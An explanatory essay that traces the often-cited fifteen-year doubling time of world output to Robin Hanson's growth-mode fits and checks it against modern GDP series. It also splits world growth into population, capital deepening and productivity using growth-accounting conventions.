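# What the Fifteen-Year Doubling Time of the World Economy Reflects

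## Where the fifteen-year figure comes from

World output, which economists also call gross world product, is the inflation-adjusted value of everything people produce worldwide in a year. Writers on long-run growth and on AI often say that it doubles about every fifteen years. They use that pace as a baseline for the growth one would expect if AI added nothing, and compare it with the faster growth AI might bring, such as a doubling every five years or every year.

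The usual source is Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a short mailing-list post from June 1998, he wrote that the economy had been in its current mode for about a century and was doubling every 15 years. He gave the same figure ten years later in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). He explained his reasons in a longer paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which he revised until 2000. That paper contains two different doubling times for the modern economy, and the fifteen-year figure comes from the version of the analysis he likes less.

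### Doubling times

A doubling time is the number of years a quantity takes to double at a steady growth rate:

doubling time = 0.693 / g

Here g is the continuous growth rate, which treats growth as compounding at every instant, and 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The continuous rate is a little lower than the year-on-year percentage reported in the news. A fifteen-year doubling time means a continuous rate of 4.6 percent, or 4.7 percent year on year.

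| Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 1% | 70 years |
| 2% | 35 years |
| 3% | 23 years |
| 3.5% | 20 years |
| 4.7% | 15 years |
| 7.2% | 10 years |
| 11.6% | 6.3 years |

Over a century, growth of 3 percent a year multiplies output by 19, while growth of 4.7 percent a year multiplies it by about 100.

### The data

Hanson took most of his numbers from the economic historian Brad De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998), which multiplies estimates of world population by estimates of income per person. The population estimates came from the economist Michael Kremer, and the incomes since 1820 came from Angus Maddison's reconstructions of national accounts. De Long had no income data for earlier periods. But between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, world population grew faster when people were richer, by about one percentage point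 a year for each extra $1,165 of income per person. De Long used that relationship to infer earlier incomes from population growth, so the premodern part of the series is derived from population estimates.

De Long also adjusted the modern end of the series. Standard measures value past and present goods at common prices and don't account for the benefit of new kinds of goods, such as antibiotics. De Long estimated that about three-quarters of spending in the 1990s went on things that did not exist in 1800. He therefore multiplied the growth of income per person since 1800 by a further factor of four, "somewhat arbitrarily" in his words. Over two centuries, this adds about 0.7 of a percentage point to annual growth. De Long published the series both ways, and Hanson used the adjusted one. From 1950 to 2000, the adjusted series doubles every 15.0 years, compared with every 17.7 years for the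 unadjusted series.

Much of the gap between fifteen years and eighteen therefore comes from one economist's round-number allowance for new goods. The allowance is defensible, since new goods do make people better off, but it means that the fifteen-year figure and ordinary GDP statistics measure different things.

Hanson replaced De Long's figures for before 10,000 B.C. with newer estimates, which start from about ten thousand people two million years ago. This left him with 54 data points and barely changed the data for the industrial era.

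### Two fits and two doubling times

Hanson proposed that history divides into a few growth modes, long periods in which world output grows at a roughly constant rate. He called them hunting, farming and industry. To test the idea, he tried two curves that pass from one mode to the next.

The first curve models total output as a sum of exponentials, one for each mode, each with its own constant growth rate. A fast-growing term can stay too small to notice for centuries and then overtake the others. Hanson chose the sizes and rates that minimized the squared errors in the logarithm of output. He needed four terms, because three gave a visibly much worse fit. The fourth has a doubling time of 58 years and matches no era that historians recognize. Hanson thought it served only to make the transition from farming to industry slow enough.

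The second curve lets the modes blend. If x is the old mode and y the new one, output is

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Economists call this formula a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) combination. When a equals 1, it reduces to the plain sum. A larger a makes the switch more abrupt, and an a close to zero stretches it over a very long time. With this extra parameter, Hanson needed only three modes.

| Mode | Sum of exponentials: doubling time | Largest term from | Blended version: doubling time | Larger contribution from |
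|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million B.C. | 224,000 years | 2 million B.C. |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 B.C. | 909 years | 4856 B.C. |
| (no clear meaning) | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In the blended version, the industrial mode doubles every 6.3 years, more than twice as fast as the world economy has grown over any long period. Hanson reconciles this with the fifteen-year figure by saying that the transition to industry is unfinished. Growth in a blend is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and for the transition from farming to industry he estimated *a* at 0.094, so the weight shifts very slowly. His fitted values put the weight on industry at about 23 percent in 1900, 45 percent in 2000 and 50 percent in 2020. The doubling time of the whole economy then falls from 27 years in 1900 to 14 in 2000 and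 12.5 in 2020, on its way to 6.3. On this reading, fifteen years was the approximate doubling time at one point in the transition, around when Hanson was writing. He kept this view in a later essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which describes the world as slowly approaching a "real" industry doubling time of about six years.

The evidence for the 6.3-year figure is mixed. Hanson preferred the blended version, which fits slightly better, with 8.5 percent less squared error for the same number of adjustable parameters, and avoids the awkward 58-year term. But it did worse on a harder test, in which he fitted both curves only to the data up to 1900 and used them to predict how much output would grow over the following century. Output actually grew by a factor of 37. The plain sum gave 35 and the blend 22, mainly because the blend put the transition around 2060.

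Growth since then does not support the blended version either. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) reports that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, a doubling time of 19 years. Adding De Long's 0.7 percentage points for new goods would shorten that to 16 years, but the blended version required between 14 and 12.5. The acceleration expected by now has not occurred, so the plain sum, which gives fifteen years, is better supported.

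Even in the adjusted series, a doubling time of fifteen years fits only part of the industrial era, the second half of the twentieth century. Growth by a factor of 37 in a century means an average doubling time of 19 years.

### Bad data and rival curves

Much of the long history is guesswork. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, reviewed the sources for premodern growth and found most of them "extremely unreliable". As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 B.C. to 400 B.C. go back to a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. De Long took his populations from Kremer, and Hanson took his series from De Long, so the farming mode also relies on that paragraph.

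Other curves also fit the data. Roodman used one in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, with no separate modes. It follows the data since 10,000 B.C. well and reaches infinite output around 2047. But when Roodman fitted it only to the data before a given date, it gave a low probability to output growing as much as it did by 1820, and again by 1870 and 1913. For the years since 1990, it predicted faster growth than actually occurred. A sharp speed-up followed by a fairly steady rate is roughly what we would expect if growth came in separate modes.

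Hanson argued that his curves fit the data better than their rivals did. A simple hyperbola, the best-known curve of the accelerating kind, missed the data by 10 percent on average, while both of his curves missed by less than 2 percent. That difference is less impressive given that his curves have eight adjustable numbers each and a simple hyperbola has two or three. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made much the same complaint in the comments under Garfinkel's post. He said that a model with twice the parameters ought to fit much better, and that a series of three exponentials fits the period after 1500 terribly. Hanson's forecast from the data up to 1900 is a stronger reply to the rivals, because extra parameters don't help a curve predict data it wasn't fitted to.

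This dispute barely affects the fifteen-year figure, which comes from the twentieth-century end of the series, where the data are far better than anything before 1800. It matters to people who extrapolate from the series, as Hanson did when he projected a next growth mode in which output doubles within weeks. Even for them, it may matter less than it seems to. *A note on historical economic growth* (Karnofsky, 2021) argues that both readings leave room for another dramatic acceleration this century.

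### The scientific journals

If a new mode starts small inside the old economy and grows at its own rate from the start, then something in the eighteenth century should already have been growing at the modern rate. Hanson looked for it and found scientific journals. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price had shown that their number had doubled about every 15 years since about 1750, when world output took around a century to double. Hanson suggested, "though only weakly", that the industrial mode might essentially be a new way of developing and spreading knowledge, through networks of specialists who write for one another, in which case published papers would be close to the fundamental unit of growth.

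The similar growth rates of journals and the economy are only weak evidence that research drives growth. The timing lends the idea some support, since journals reached this pace a century and a half before the economy did.

Price offered several doubling times, which Hanson (1998) quoted in another mailing-list post, *Re: Why growth may stay slow*. A loose count of scientific work and workers doubles in 10 years, a stricter one in 15, and a count of only the very best work in about 20. With that much choice, it is easy to find a figure that matches the world economy. The journal count is also uncertain. Price counted every journal ever founded, including those that had stopped publishing. Mabe (2003), in *The growth and number of journals*, counted only refereed journals still publishing in 2001 and traced their launches back to 1665. He found growth of 3.46 percent a year, a doubling time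 of 20 years. The doubling time fell to 16 years between 1945 and 1976, then rose to about 22. His method leaves out early journals that later folded, so the true growth was probably slower still.

The suggestion can also be adjusted to fit either curve. Hanson matches an industrial doubling time of 15 years with the growth in papers, and one of 6.3 years with a very broad measure of "scientific"-like activity, although the fastest-growing measure he lists, the number of American engineers, doubles only every 10 years. And if the economy really is in the middle of a long transition, its doubling time matches the journals' fifteen years only by coincidence, because of when it was measured.

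Even if the economy and the number of journals grew at exactly the same rate, that would not show which caused the other. When two quantities each grow steadily, an investigator can compare only their growth rates, because there are no fluctuations to match up. Rich countries can afford more scientists, and more scientists start more journals (Mabe found that the number of journals closely tracks the number of researchers). Economic growth could therefore be producing the journals, or wider schooling could be producing both. To find out how much research contributes to growth, one has to break growth into its components and measure each.

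### Taking growth apart

The pieces have to be growth rates, because growth rates add and doubling times do not. World output is population multiplied by output per person, so its continuous growth rate is the growth rate of population plus the growth rate of output per person. Doubling times combine through their reciprocals:

1/T = 1/T₁ + 1/T₂

Two sources of growth that would each double output in 30 years on their own will together double it in 15.

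A source's contribution to growth therefore has a fixed size in percentage points, but not in years of doubling time. Suppose that research and another source each contribute one of the 4.6 percentage points. Removing research raises the doubling time from 15 years to 19, and then removing the other source raises it from 19 to 26. Research seems to account for four years and the other source for seven, although their contributions are equal. If the other source is removed first, it seems to account for four years and research for seven, so the statement that research accounts for "five of the fifteen years" has no fixed meaning.

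Growth in world output can be divided into four parts. The simplest is population growth, because more people produce more. Capital deepening is growth in the machines, buildings and other capital available to each worker. Catch-up is the part of a poorer country's growth in output per person that exceeds growth at the frontier, and it comes largely from adopting what richer countries already do. The frontier economies are the countries with the highest productivity, and economists usually use the United States to represent them. The fourth part is innovation in the frontier economies, which have no one ahead of them to copy.

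The standard tool is growth accounting, which splits output growth into the contributions of labor, capital and total factor productivity (TFP), the growth that measured increases in labor and capital do not explain. TFP includes the effects of better management and errors in the data as well as technology, though people often read it as technology alone. The four pieces overlap with these categories. A country catches up partly by installing machines, which growth accounting counts as capital, and partly by learning better methods, which count toward TFP. Adding catch-up to capital deepening without adjusting for this overlap would count the machines twice.

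Organized research is research and development that people do as a paid, specialized job in firms, universities and government laboratories. A country's research intensity is the share of its workers or its spending that goes into it. This definition excludes innovations such as a machinist finding a quicker way to set up a lathe or a shop rearranging its stockroom, and it could exclude a lot of innovation. Hanson, who had once wondered whether published papers were the unit of growth, wrote in IEEE Spectrum in 2008 that most small innovative gains come from hands-on builders and users, not from research labs.

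## Measuring world growth since 1950 and taking out population

Checking the fifteen-year figure takes two values of world output and a logarithm. If output is Y₀ in one year and Y₁ n years later, the continuous growth rate is

g = ln(Y₁ / Y₀) / n

and the doubling time is 0.693 / g. Angus Maddison put world output at $5.33 trillion in 1950 and $16.02 trillion in 1973, in 1990 prices. Output therefore grew by a factor of 3.005 in 23 years. The logarithm of 3.005 is 1.100, so the growth rate is 1.100 / 23, or 4.8 percent a year, and the doubling time is 14.5 years.

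Nearly all the disagreement about the doubling time comes from the choice of data and years. The same formula gives a doubling time of anywhere from 14.5 to about 25 years, depending on the period.

### Where the numbers come from

Researchers estimate world output by adding up national accounts, which requires converting rupees, yuan and euros into a common unit. Most long-run series use international dollars. One international dollar buys what one US dollar bought in the United States in a chosen base year. Economists call the conversion rates purchasing power parities (PPPs). A haircut in Delhi counts for much less than one in New York at market exchange rates, but about the same at PPPs.

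Maddison's estimates stop in 2008. *Maddison Project Database 2023* (Bolt and van Zanden) continues his work up to 2022 for 169 countries. *Penn World Table version 11.0* (Feenstra, Inklaar and Timmer, 2025), the other large academic source, covers 185 countries from 1950 to 2023. The World Bank publishes world output adjusted for both inflation and living costs, but only from 1990. The International Monetary Fund's PPP totals go back to 1980 but are in current prices, so they include inflation.

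Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* joins two of these series. It uses the World Bank's figures from 1990 onward and, for earlier years, works backward from the 1990 value using the Maddison Project's growth rates. This is a sound way to join series measured in different prices because it carries over growth rates, not dollar amounts. But the joined series has only one value per decade between 1950 and 1990, so it has none for 1973, the year usually taken as the end of the postwar boom.

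The table below therefore uses Maddison's own estimates for the early periods and the World Bank's for the later ones. Each row uses only one series.

| Period | Series | Output grew by a factor of | Growth per year (continuous) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1973 | Maddison, 1990 prices | 3.01 | 4.8% | 14.5 years |
| 1973–1989 | Maddison, 1990 prices | 1.66 | 3.2% | 21.9 years |
| 1989–2008 | Maddison, 1990 prices | 1.92 | 3.4% | 20.2 years |
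| 1990–2000 | World Bank, 2021 prices | 1.32 | 2.8% | 25.1 years |
| 2000–2019 | World Bank, 2021 prices | 1.93 | 3.5% | 20.0 years |
| 2019–2025 | World Bank, 2021 prices | 1.18 | 2.8% | 24.6 years |

A fifteen-year doubling time fits the boom of 1950–73 but no period since. Chaining Maddison's growth up to 1989 to the World Bank's from 1990, and leaving out the year between them, gives average growth of 3.7 percent a year from 1950 to 2025, a doubling time of 19 years. The same method gives about 3.0 percent and 23 years for 1973–2000. From 2000 to 2025, using the World Bank series alone, growth averaged 3.3 percent a year, a doubling time of 21 years.

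Recent growth implies a doubling time of slightly more than twenty years. From 2000 to 2019 the doubling time was almost exactly twenty years. It was 25 years for 2019–2025, but that period includes the pandemic, when output fell by 2.8 percent in 2020. Growth from 2022 to 2025 averaged 3.3 percent a year, which implies a doubling time of 21 years.

### What each choice changes

Over short periods, measured growth depends mostly on the start and end years. Starting in 2020 instead of 2019 raises average annual growth through 2025 from 2.8 to 4.0 percent and cuts the doubling time from 25 years to 17.5, because 2020 was the bottom of the recession. The World Bank series has a similar problem because it begins in 1990, just as the Soviet economies collapsed. In Maddison's figures, the countries of the former Soviet Union produced only 10 percent more in 2008 than in 1989. Average growth over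 the whole World Bank series, from 1990 to 2025, gives a doubling time of 22 years, partly because of when the data start.

Another way to reduce the influence of the end years is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of output. The slope is a weighted average of each year's growth, with the heaviest weights in the middle of the period and very light ones at either end. A recession in the last year therefore has little effect on the slope, as does a real change of pace in the last few years. This usually makes the method a good way to estimate a long-run average, but it is a poor way to detect a recent acceleration.

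Market exchange rates give poorer countries less weight than PPPs do, because much of what people there buy from one another, such as haircuts, rent and school lessons, is cheap in dollars. When poorer countries grow faster than rich ones, world growth is therefore lower at market rates than at PPPs. The effect of weighting can be seen with China, whose share of world output in Maddison's PPP figures rose from 8 percent in 1989 to 17 percent in 2008. The world grew 3.4 percent a year over that period, but without China it grew 2.8 percent a year, with a doubling time of 24 years. Market rates give China less weight, which pulls world growth down toward that lower figure. PPPs are better for measuring how much people produce, while market rates suit questions about money that crosses borders, such as whether a country can pay for imported machinery.

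The price base has a subtler effect on measured world growth. A new set of PPPs multiplies a country's output by the same number in every year, so it doesn't change that country's growth rate. But it does change each country's weight in the world total, which can change the growth rate of the world. In *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (2024), Bolt and van Zanden compared several price benchmarks, mainly to see how they affected estimates of incomes before 1940. They kept Maddison's 1990 benchmark and added one from 2011 for the years after 1990. The current World Bank series and the Penn World Table both use price comparisons for 2021.

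The national data can change too. The Penn World Table now uses China's official growth figures (Groningen Growth and Development Centre, *Penn World Table version 11.0 is published*, 2025). Earlier versions used Maddison and the economist Harry Wu's adjusted series, which shows slower growth. At the shares above, each extra percentage point of Chinese growth adds 0.08 of a point to world growth in 1989 and 0.17 in 2008. If the official figures overstate Chinese growth by two points, they overstate world growth in the 2000s by about a third of a point.

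None of this brings the doubling time for recent decades down to fifteen years. The World Bank's figures show growth of 3.2 percent a year for 1990–2010, and Maddison's show 3.4 percent for 1989–2008. The recession of 2009 explains some of that gap. The corresponding doubling times, 22 and 20 years, are the furthest apart that the two series get. Hanson's fifteen-year fit used De Long's series, which includes an allowance for new goods that none of the sources here has.

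### Taking out population

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) estimate that world output per person grew by 2.07 percent a year from 1950 to 2024. They used this rate as a baseline for a chart of AI scenarios. To calculate it, they added up national output from the Maddison Project Database for 1950 to 2022 and extended the total to 2024 with Our World in Data's figures, which they rescaled to match in 2022. They then divided by the United Nations' population estimates and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of output per person.

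As a continuous rate, that is ln(1.0207), or 2.05 percent. World population rose from about 2.5 billion in 1950 to 8.2 billion in 2024, which is 1.60 percent a year. The sum is

2.05 + 1.60 = 3.65 percent a year

and the doubling time is 19 years. Population accounts for 1.60 of the 3.65 points, or 44 percent. With no growth in population and the same growth per person, world output would have doubled every 34 years.

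The sum is slightly inconsistent because it combines a growth rate from a fitted line for output per person with an end-to-end rate for population. Using end-to-end rates for both, from the same chained data as before, gives 2.10 percent for output per person and 1.56 percent for population, so population's share is 43 percent. The two results agree, which supports the arithmetic but does little to confirm the underlying data, because both calculations rely on Maddison's reconstructions for the years before 1990.

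The choice of population estimate hardly matters. The US Census Bureau estimates the 1950 world population at 2.56 billion and the Maddison Project at 2.52 billion, a difference that changes the annual growth rate over 74 years by 0.02 percentage points.

The long average hides a good deal of movement:

| Period | Output | Population | Output per person | Population's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
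| 1950–1973 | 4.78% | 1.91% | 2.87% | 40% |
| 1973–1989 | 3.16% | 1.75% | 1.41% | 55% |
| 1990–2000 | 2.76% | 1.51% | 1.25% | 55% |
| 2000–2019 | 3.46% | 1.23% | 2.24% | 35% |
| 2019–2025 | 2.82% | 0.91% | 1.90% | 32% |

(The first two rows use Maddison's figures and the rest the World Bank's. Small discrepancies come from rounding.)

Population growth falls from each row to the next. Growth in output per person drops by half after 1973, stays low until the end of the century, and then recovers to a little over 2 percent. This recovery is why population's share of growth has fallen so much since 2000.

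The table also shows why the world no longer doubles its output every fifteen years. Output growth fell by 2.0 percentage points between 1950–73 and 2019–25. Slower population growth and slower growth in output per person each account for 1.0 point of that fall. The split is also about even when 1950–73 is compared with the whole of 2000–2025, so it does not depend on the pandemic years. If population had kept growing at its 1950–73 rate while output per person grew at its actual rate, the doubling time since 2019 would have been about 18 years instead of 25.

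This split is an accounting exercise that counts each additional person as adding the average amount of output. Most of the additional people were born in countries where output per person is far below average. Sub-Saharan Africa's population grew more than sixfold between 1950 and 2022, while Western Europe's grew by about 40 percent. In 2008, output per person in Africa was less than a quarter of the world average. The additional people therefore added less than the average amount each, and their growing numbers held down world output per person. Population growth explains less of the growth in world output when countries are weighted by output instead of population. The split also can't show what would have happened with fewer people, who would have had more land and machinery each, but there would have been fewer of them to invent things.

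### How population growth rose and fell

After the Second World War, death rates in poorer countries fell quickly while birth rates stayed high, and the world's population began to grow faster than ever before. The growth rate peaked in 1963. Our World in Data gives the peak as 2.3 percent in one article and as 2.2 percent, for 1962 and 1963, in another.

The peak looks sharper than the underlying trend because it follows a sudden dip. In the Census Bureau's figures, world population growth fell to about 1.4 percent a year during the Chinese famine of 1959–61, then returned to 2.2 percent by 1963 as births in China recovered. The 1950–73 average of 1.9 percent is a better guide to the era than the peak year.

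Population growth has slowed fairly smoothly since then. It averaged 1.6 percent a year from 1975 to 2000, and Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* shows it below 1 percent by 2020. It is now about 0.9 percent, with 132 million births and 63 million deaths a year.

The world's population now grows by 69 million people a year, almost the same as in 1963, when it grew by about 70 million. The growth rate has more than halved because the population is about two and a half times as big. The doubling time of world output depends on this rate, so a similar number of added people now contributes less than half as much to the growth rate of output.

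United Nations demographers expect the slowdown to continue. Their 2024 projections, as reported in Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024), show population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then declining slightly. Growth until the peak would average about 0.4 percent a year, a quarter of the average since 1950.

### People, workers and hours

Children and retired people count as population but mostly do not produce measured output. Economists who want to know how productive people are at work therefore divide output by the working-age population, by the number of people employed or by the hours they work. The growth rates still add:

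output growth = population growth + growth in the working-age share + growth in hours per working-age person + growth in output per hour

Whatever moves into the first three terms comes out of the last.

The share of people aged 15 to 64 rose from about 60 percent in 1950 to about 65 percent now. Over those 74 years, the working-age population therefore grew 1.71 percent a year, 0.11 percentage points faster than the whole population, which grew 1.60 percent. The difference is larger over shorter periods, and its direction changes, because children born in a baby boom start working only fifteen or twenty years later. The working-age share fell to about 57 percent by 1970, so until then the working-age population grew a quarter of a point a year more slowly than the whole population. After 1970 the share rose again, and the working-age population grew about a quarter of a point faster. The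 population boom of the 1960s thus reached the world's workforce in the 1980s, when population growth was already slowing.

Hours worked are harder to estimate because the Penn World Table includes employment figures for most countries but average hours for only some of them. Any worldwide estimate back to 1950 therefore involves guesswork. The last row below is based on an illustrative assumption that hours per working-age person fell by 0.3 percent a year.

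| Measure of labor, 1950–2024 | Growth in labor | Growth in output per unit of labor | Labor's share of output growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.60% | 2.05% | 44% |
| Working-age population | 1.71% | 1.94% | 47% |
| Hours worked (illustrative) | 1.41% | 2.24% | 39% |

The choice of measure moves the headcount's share of growth by several percentage points in either direction, but total growth stays the same and "about two fifths" is a fair description under any of the three measures. The choice does affect everything that follows, because if people work fewer hours, output per person understates how fast production methods are improving. Some of the improvement went into free time. Growth accounting normally uses hours for that reason, where data on them exist. Adding population growth to growth in output per hour overstates the growth of output by the amount that hours per person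 have fallen.

### Signs of a badly done calculation

Several mistakes can bring the answer close to fifteen years, or well below it.

- Dividing amounts in different prices. The World Bank's figure for 2025 is $180 trillion in 2021 prices and Maddison's for 1950 is $5.33 trillion in 1990 prices. Dividing one by the other gives growth of 4.7 percent a year and a doubling time of 14.8 years. It looks like a confirmation of Hanson, but about a point a year of that growth comes from the change in the value of a dollar.
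- Leaving inflation in. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for World*, a table of World Bank data in current US dollars, has output per person rising from $452 in 1960 to $760 in 1969. That is 5.8 percent a year, about twice Maddison's inflation-adjusted rate for 1950–73.
- Quoting a boom as the norm. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2021 remark by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that he expected growth to stay "at 5%/year" until a sudden catastrophe. World output last grew that fast over a sustained period before 1973.
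- Comparing output per person with total output. Set against a baseline of 2 percent, which is growth per person, ordinary growth in total output of 3.3 percent looks like an acceleration of more than half.
- Adding up a changing list of countries. A world total jumps when a country enters the data, and it counts some output twice if it includes both the Soviet Union and Russia. O'Neill and colleagues dealt with the second problem by dividing the Soviet, Yugoslav and Czechoslovak totals among today's countries, using each one's share in the first year with separate figures.
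- Using the wrong column. The Penn World Table has several versions of real output. Feenstra and colleagues recommend the one that follows national-accounts growth rates for comparing growth, and the ones at current PPPs only for comparing countries within a single year.
- Giving no date for the data. The World Bank's *What's new in the World Development Indicators* (2026) describes a quarterly update that revised past figures as well as adding new ones, so two people who download the same series six months apart can get different growth rates for the same years.

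## Separating capital deepening from productivity growth

World output per person has grown by about 2.05 percent a year since 1950. Part of that growth came from capital, since a worker with a tractor harvests more than a worker with a scythe. The rest came from using workers and machines better. Economists with identical data can attribute a third of the growth to capital or none of it, depending on their convention for crediting capital.

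### The growth accounting equation

Growth accounting starts from a production function, a formula that relates output to the inputs that produce it. The usual choice is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = A Kᵅ L¹⁻ᵅ

Y is output, K is the capital stock, and L is labor, measured in workers or preferably in hours. A is total factor productivity (TFP). The exponent α lies between 0 and 1. If capital rises by 1 percent and labor stays the same, output rises by α percent.

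Because the two exponents add up to one, doubling both capital and labor doubles output. With α at one third, doubling capital alone raises output by only 26 percent. A second doubling adds another 26 percent but takes twice as much new capital as the first. Economists call this pattern diminishing returns.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the change in each logarithm over time is a growth rate. Writing g(Y) for the growth rate of Y, and likewise for the others,

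g(Y) = α g(K) + (1 – α) g(L) + g(A)

Subtracting g(L) from both sides gives the equation for output per worker:

g(Y/L) = α g(K/L) + g(A)

The first term on the right is the contribution of capital deepening. Economists can't observe A directly, so they measure the other terms and treat the remainder as TFP growth.

They also need a value for α. If markets are competitive, owners of capital earn what their capital adds to output, so α equals capital's share of national income. *Growth accounting in economic history* (Crafts and Woltjer, 2021) reports that historians use shares between 0.25 and 0.40, and that one third is a good approximation for long periods and comparisons between countries.

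### Two ways to credit capital

The economist Robert Solow used this equation in 1957 to study American growth from 1909 to 1949. His convention attributes to capital all the output growth that comes from increases in capital per worker, whatever caused those increases. But better technology can cause them. When a new process makes factories more profitable, firms build more of them, and Solow's convention counts the resulting output growth as capital's contribution.

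The other convention credits capital only when it grows faster than output. To derive it, divide both sides of the production function by Yᵅ and solve for output per worker:

Y/L = (K/Y)^(α/(1 – α)) × A^(1/(1 – α))

In growth rates, this becomes

g(Y/L) = [α/(1 – α)] g(K/Y) + [1/(1 – α)] g(A)

Capital now contributes only through the capital-output ratio, K/Y. In the standard growth model, the long-run ratio depends on the share of income people invest but not on the level of technology. Jones (2016), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, recommends this form for crediting technology with the investment it induces.

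Suppose that α is one third, output per worker grows 2 percent a year and the capital-output ratio is constant. Capital per worker must then also grow 2 percent a year. Under Solow's convention, that growth in capital per worker is multiplied by α, so capital deepening accounts for one third of the growth in output per worker and TFP accounts for the rest. Under the capital-output convention, capital deepening accounts for none of the growth, because the ratio is constant.

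| Convention | Capital | Productivity | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solow's | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.0 |
| Capital-output ratio | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The conversion factor between the two productivity figures is 1/(1 – α), or 1.5 when α is one third. It exceeds 1 because higher productivity also leads to more investment. If a better method raises output by 1 percent and people keep investing the same share of their income, investment also rises by 1 percent. Capital eventually grows by 1 percent, which adds another third of a percent to output. That extra output leads to more investment and capital, which adds a ninth of a percent, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + … is 1.5.

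Solow's convention measures how much output per worker would have grown over a given period if capital per worker had grown as it did but TFP had stayed constant. In the example, that is 0.67 percent a year. The capital-output convention measures how much growth would eventually disappear if TFP stopped growing and people kept investing the same share of their income. In the example, all of it would. The second measure is the relevant one for working out what research contributes to growth, provided the period is long enough for investment to respond. If capital wears out at 5 percent a year, the workforce grows 1 percent a year and output per worker grows 2 percent a year, half of that response takes about 13 years.

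The choice of α matters less under the capital-output convention, where capital accounts for none of the 2 points at any value of α, as long as the capital-output ratio is constant. Under Solow's convention, capital accounts for 0.5 of the 2 points if α is 0.25 and 0.8 if α is 0.40.

The second convention doesn't cleanly separate causes either. Jones reports that American equipment prices have fallen by more than a factor of three since 1960 relative to other prices, while the share of GDP spent on equipment has held steady. The same share of income therefore buys more equipment, which can raise the capital-output ratio. The convention attributes that increase to capital, even though technical progress in making equipment lowered the prices.

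### Estimates for the world

In *Growth Accounting within the International Comparison Program*, Dale Jorgenson (2009), a Harvard economist who did much to develop modern growth accounting, split the growth of world output into input growth and productivity growth for three periods between 1989 and 2006. "Surprisingly," he wrote, "input growth greatly predominates!"

The result is less surprising than it sounds because labor is an input, and population growth alone contributed 1.60 of the 3.65 percentage points of annual output growth from 1950 to 2024. If the capital-output ratio had stayed constant, capital would have contributed another 0.68 points under Solow's convention, bringing the inputs' share of growth to 62 percent.

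*World Productivity* (Fernald, Esfahani and Hobijn, 2022) gives more detailed estimates, based on data from 40 or more countries that produce about 80 percent of world output at market exchange rates. The first of its two calculations assumes competitive markets, so that all income not paid to workers is a return on capital. The second allows for markups, the amounts by which firms' prices exceed the cost of producing one more unit. Some income is then pure profit, so capital's share of income is smaller and the same growth in capital explains less of the growth in output.

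| Period | Markups | Output growth | Capital | Hours | TFP | TFP's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2007 | No | 3.15 | 1.04 | 0.83 | 1.28 | 41% |
| 1996–2007 | Yes | 3.15 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 1.54 | 49% |
| 2001–2014 | No | 2.37 | 1.35 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 8% |
| 2001–2014 | Yes | 2.37 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 32% |

Allowing for markups nearly quadruples estimated TFP growth for 2001–14. The size of the adjustment depends on how much income is pure profit, which Fernald and colleagues put at nearly 20 percent of world output by the end of the period. They used the interest rate on medium-grade American corporate bonds to estimate the required return on capital and treated income above that return as profit. Some of this profit may be a return on assets missing from the data, such as land or a firm's know-how, so the true adjustment could be smaller.

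Estimates of TFP growth depend as much on the period as on the method. Without markups, TFP growth was 0.12 percent a year in 2001–04 and 2.21 percent in 2005–07. Most of that difference reflects shifts in working hours between high-wage and low-wage countries. The hours data are themselves uncertain. Between two editions of the underlying database, the estimated contribution of hours in 2001–04 fell from 1.44 percentage points to 0.67, largely because the compilers changed how they estimated hours in China and India.

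The International Monetary Fund's decomposition covers more of the world, with 140 countries from 1995 to 2023. In the Fund's April 2024 *World Economic Outlook*, Li, Maggi and colleagues (2024) multiply the growth of each input by its share of output, as Solow did, and find that slower TFP growth explains more than half of the decline in world growth since the financial crisis of 2008–09. TFP growth fell from 2.5 percent a year in 2001–07 to 0.7 percent after the pandemic in emerging economies, and from 2 percent to almost zero in low-income countries.

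In the advanced economies, TFP growth fell from 1.3 percent in 1995–2000 to 0.2 percent after the pandemic. This 1.1-point drop accounts for half of the slowdown in their output growth. The other half includes weaker investment, but firms may have cut some of that investment because productivity was growing more slowly. If α is one third and investment has enough time to adjust, a 1.1-point fall in TFP growth lowers output growth by 1.65 points, or about three quarters of the slowdown.

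These studies cover only recent decades. A rough calculation for the whole period since 1950 can use growth in output per person of 2.05 percent a year and an α of one third. It also needs the growth rate of the world's capital-output ratio, but that figure is missing, so the table uses several possible values.

| Assumed growth in capital-output ratio | Capital (Solow) | TFP (Solow) | Capital (ratio) | Productivity (ratio) |
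|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% a year | 0.68 | 1.37 | 0 | 2.05 |
| 0.5% a year | 0.85 | 1.20 | 0.25 | 1.80 |
| 1% a year | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.50 | 1.55 |

Growth of 1 percent a year would have more than doubled the ratio since 1950, so the last row is a fairly extreme case. Growth in the American ratio added only 0.1 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour from 1948 to 2013, according to Jones. This puts TFP's share of the growth in world output between 28 and 38 percent under Solow's convention, and between 42 and 56 percent under the other. The choice of convention changes this share more than the uncertainty about capital does. The calculation measures labor in people instead of hours and counts the effects of education as productivity growth.

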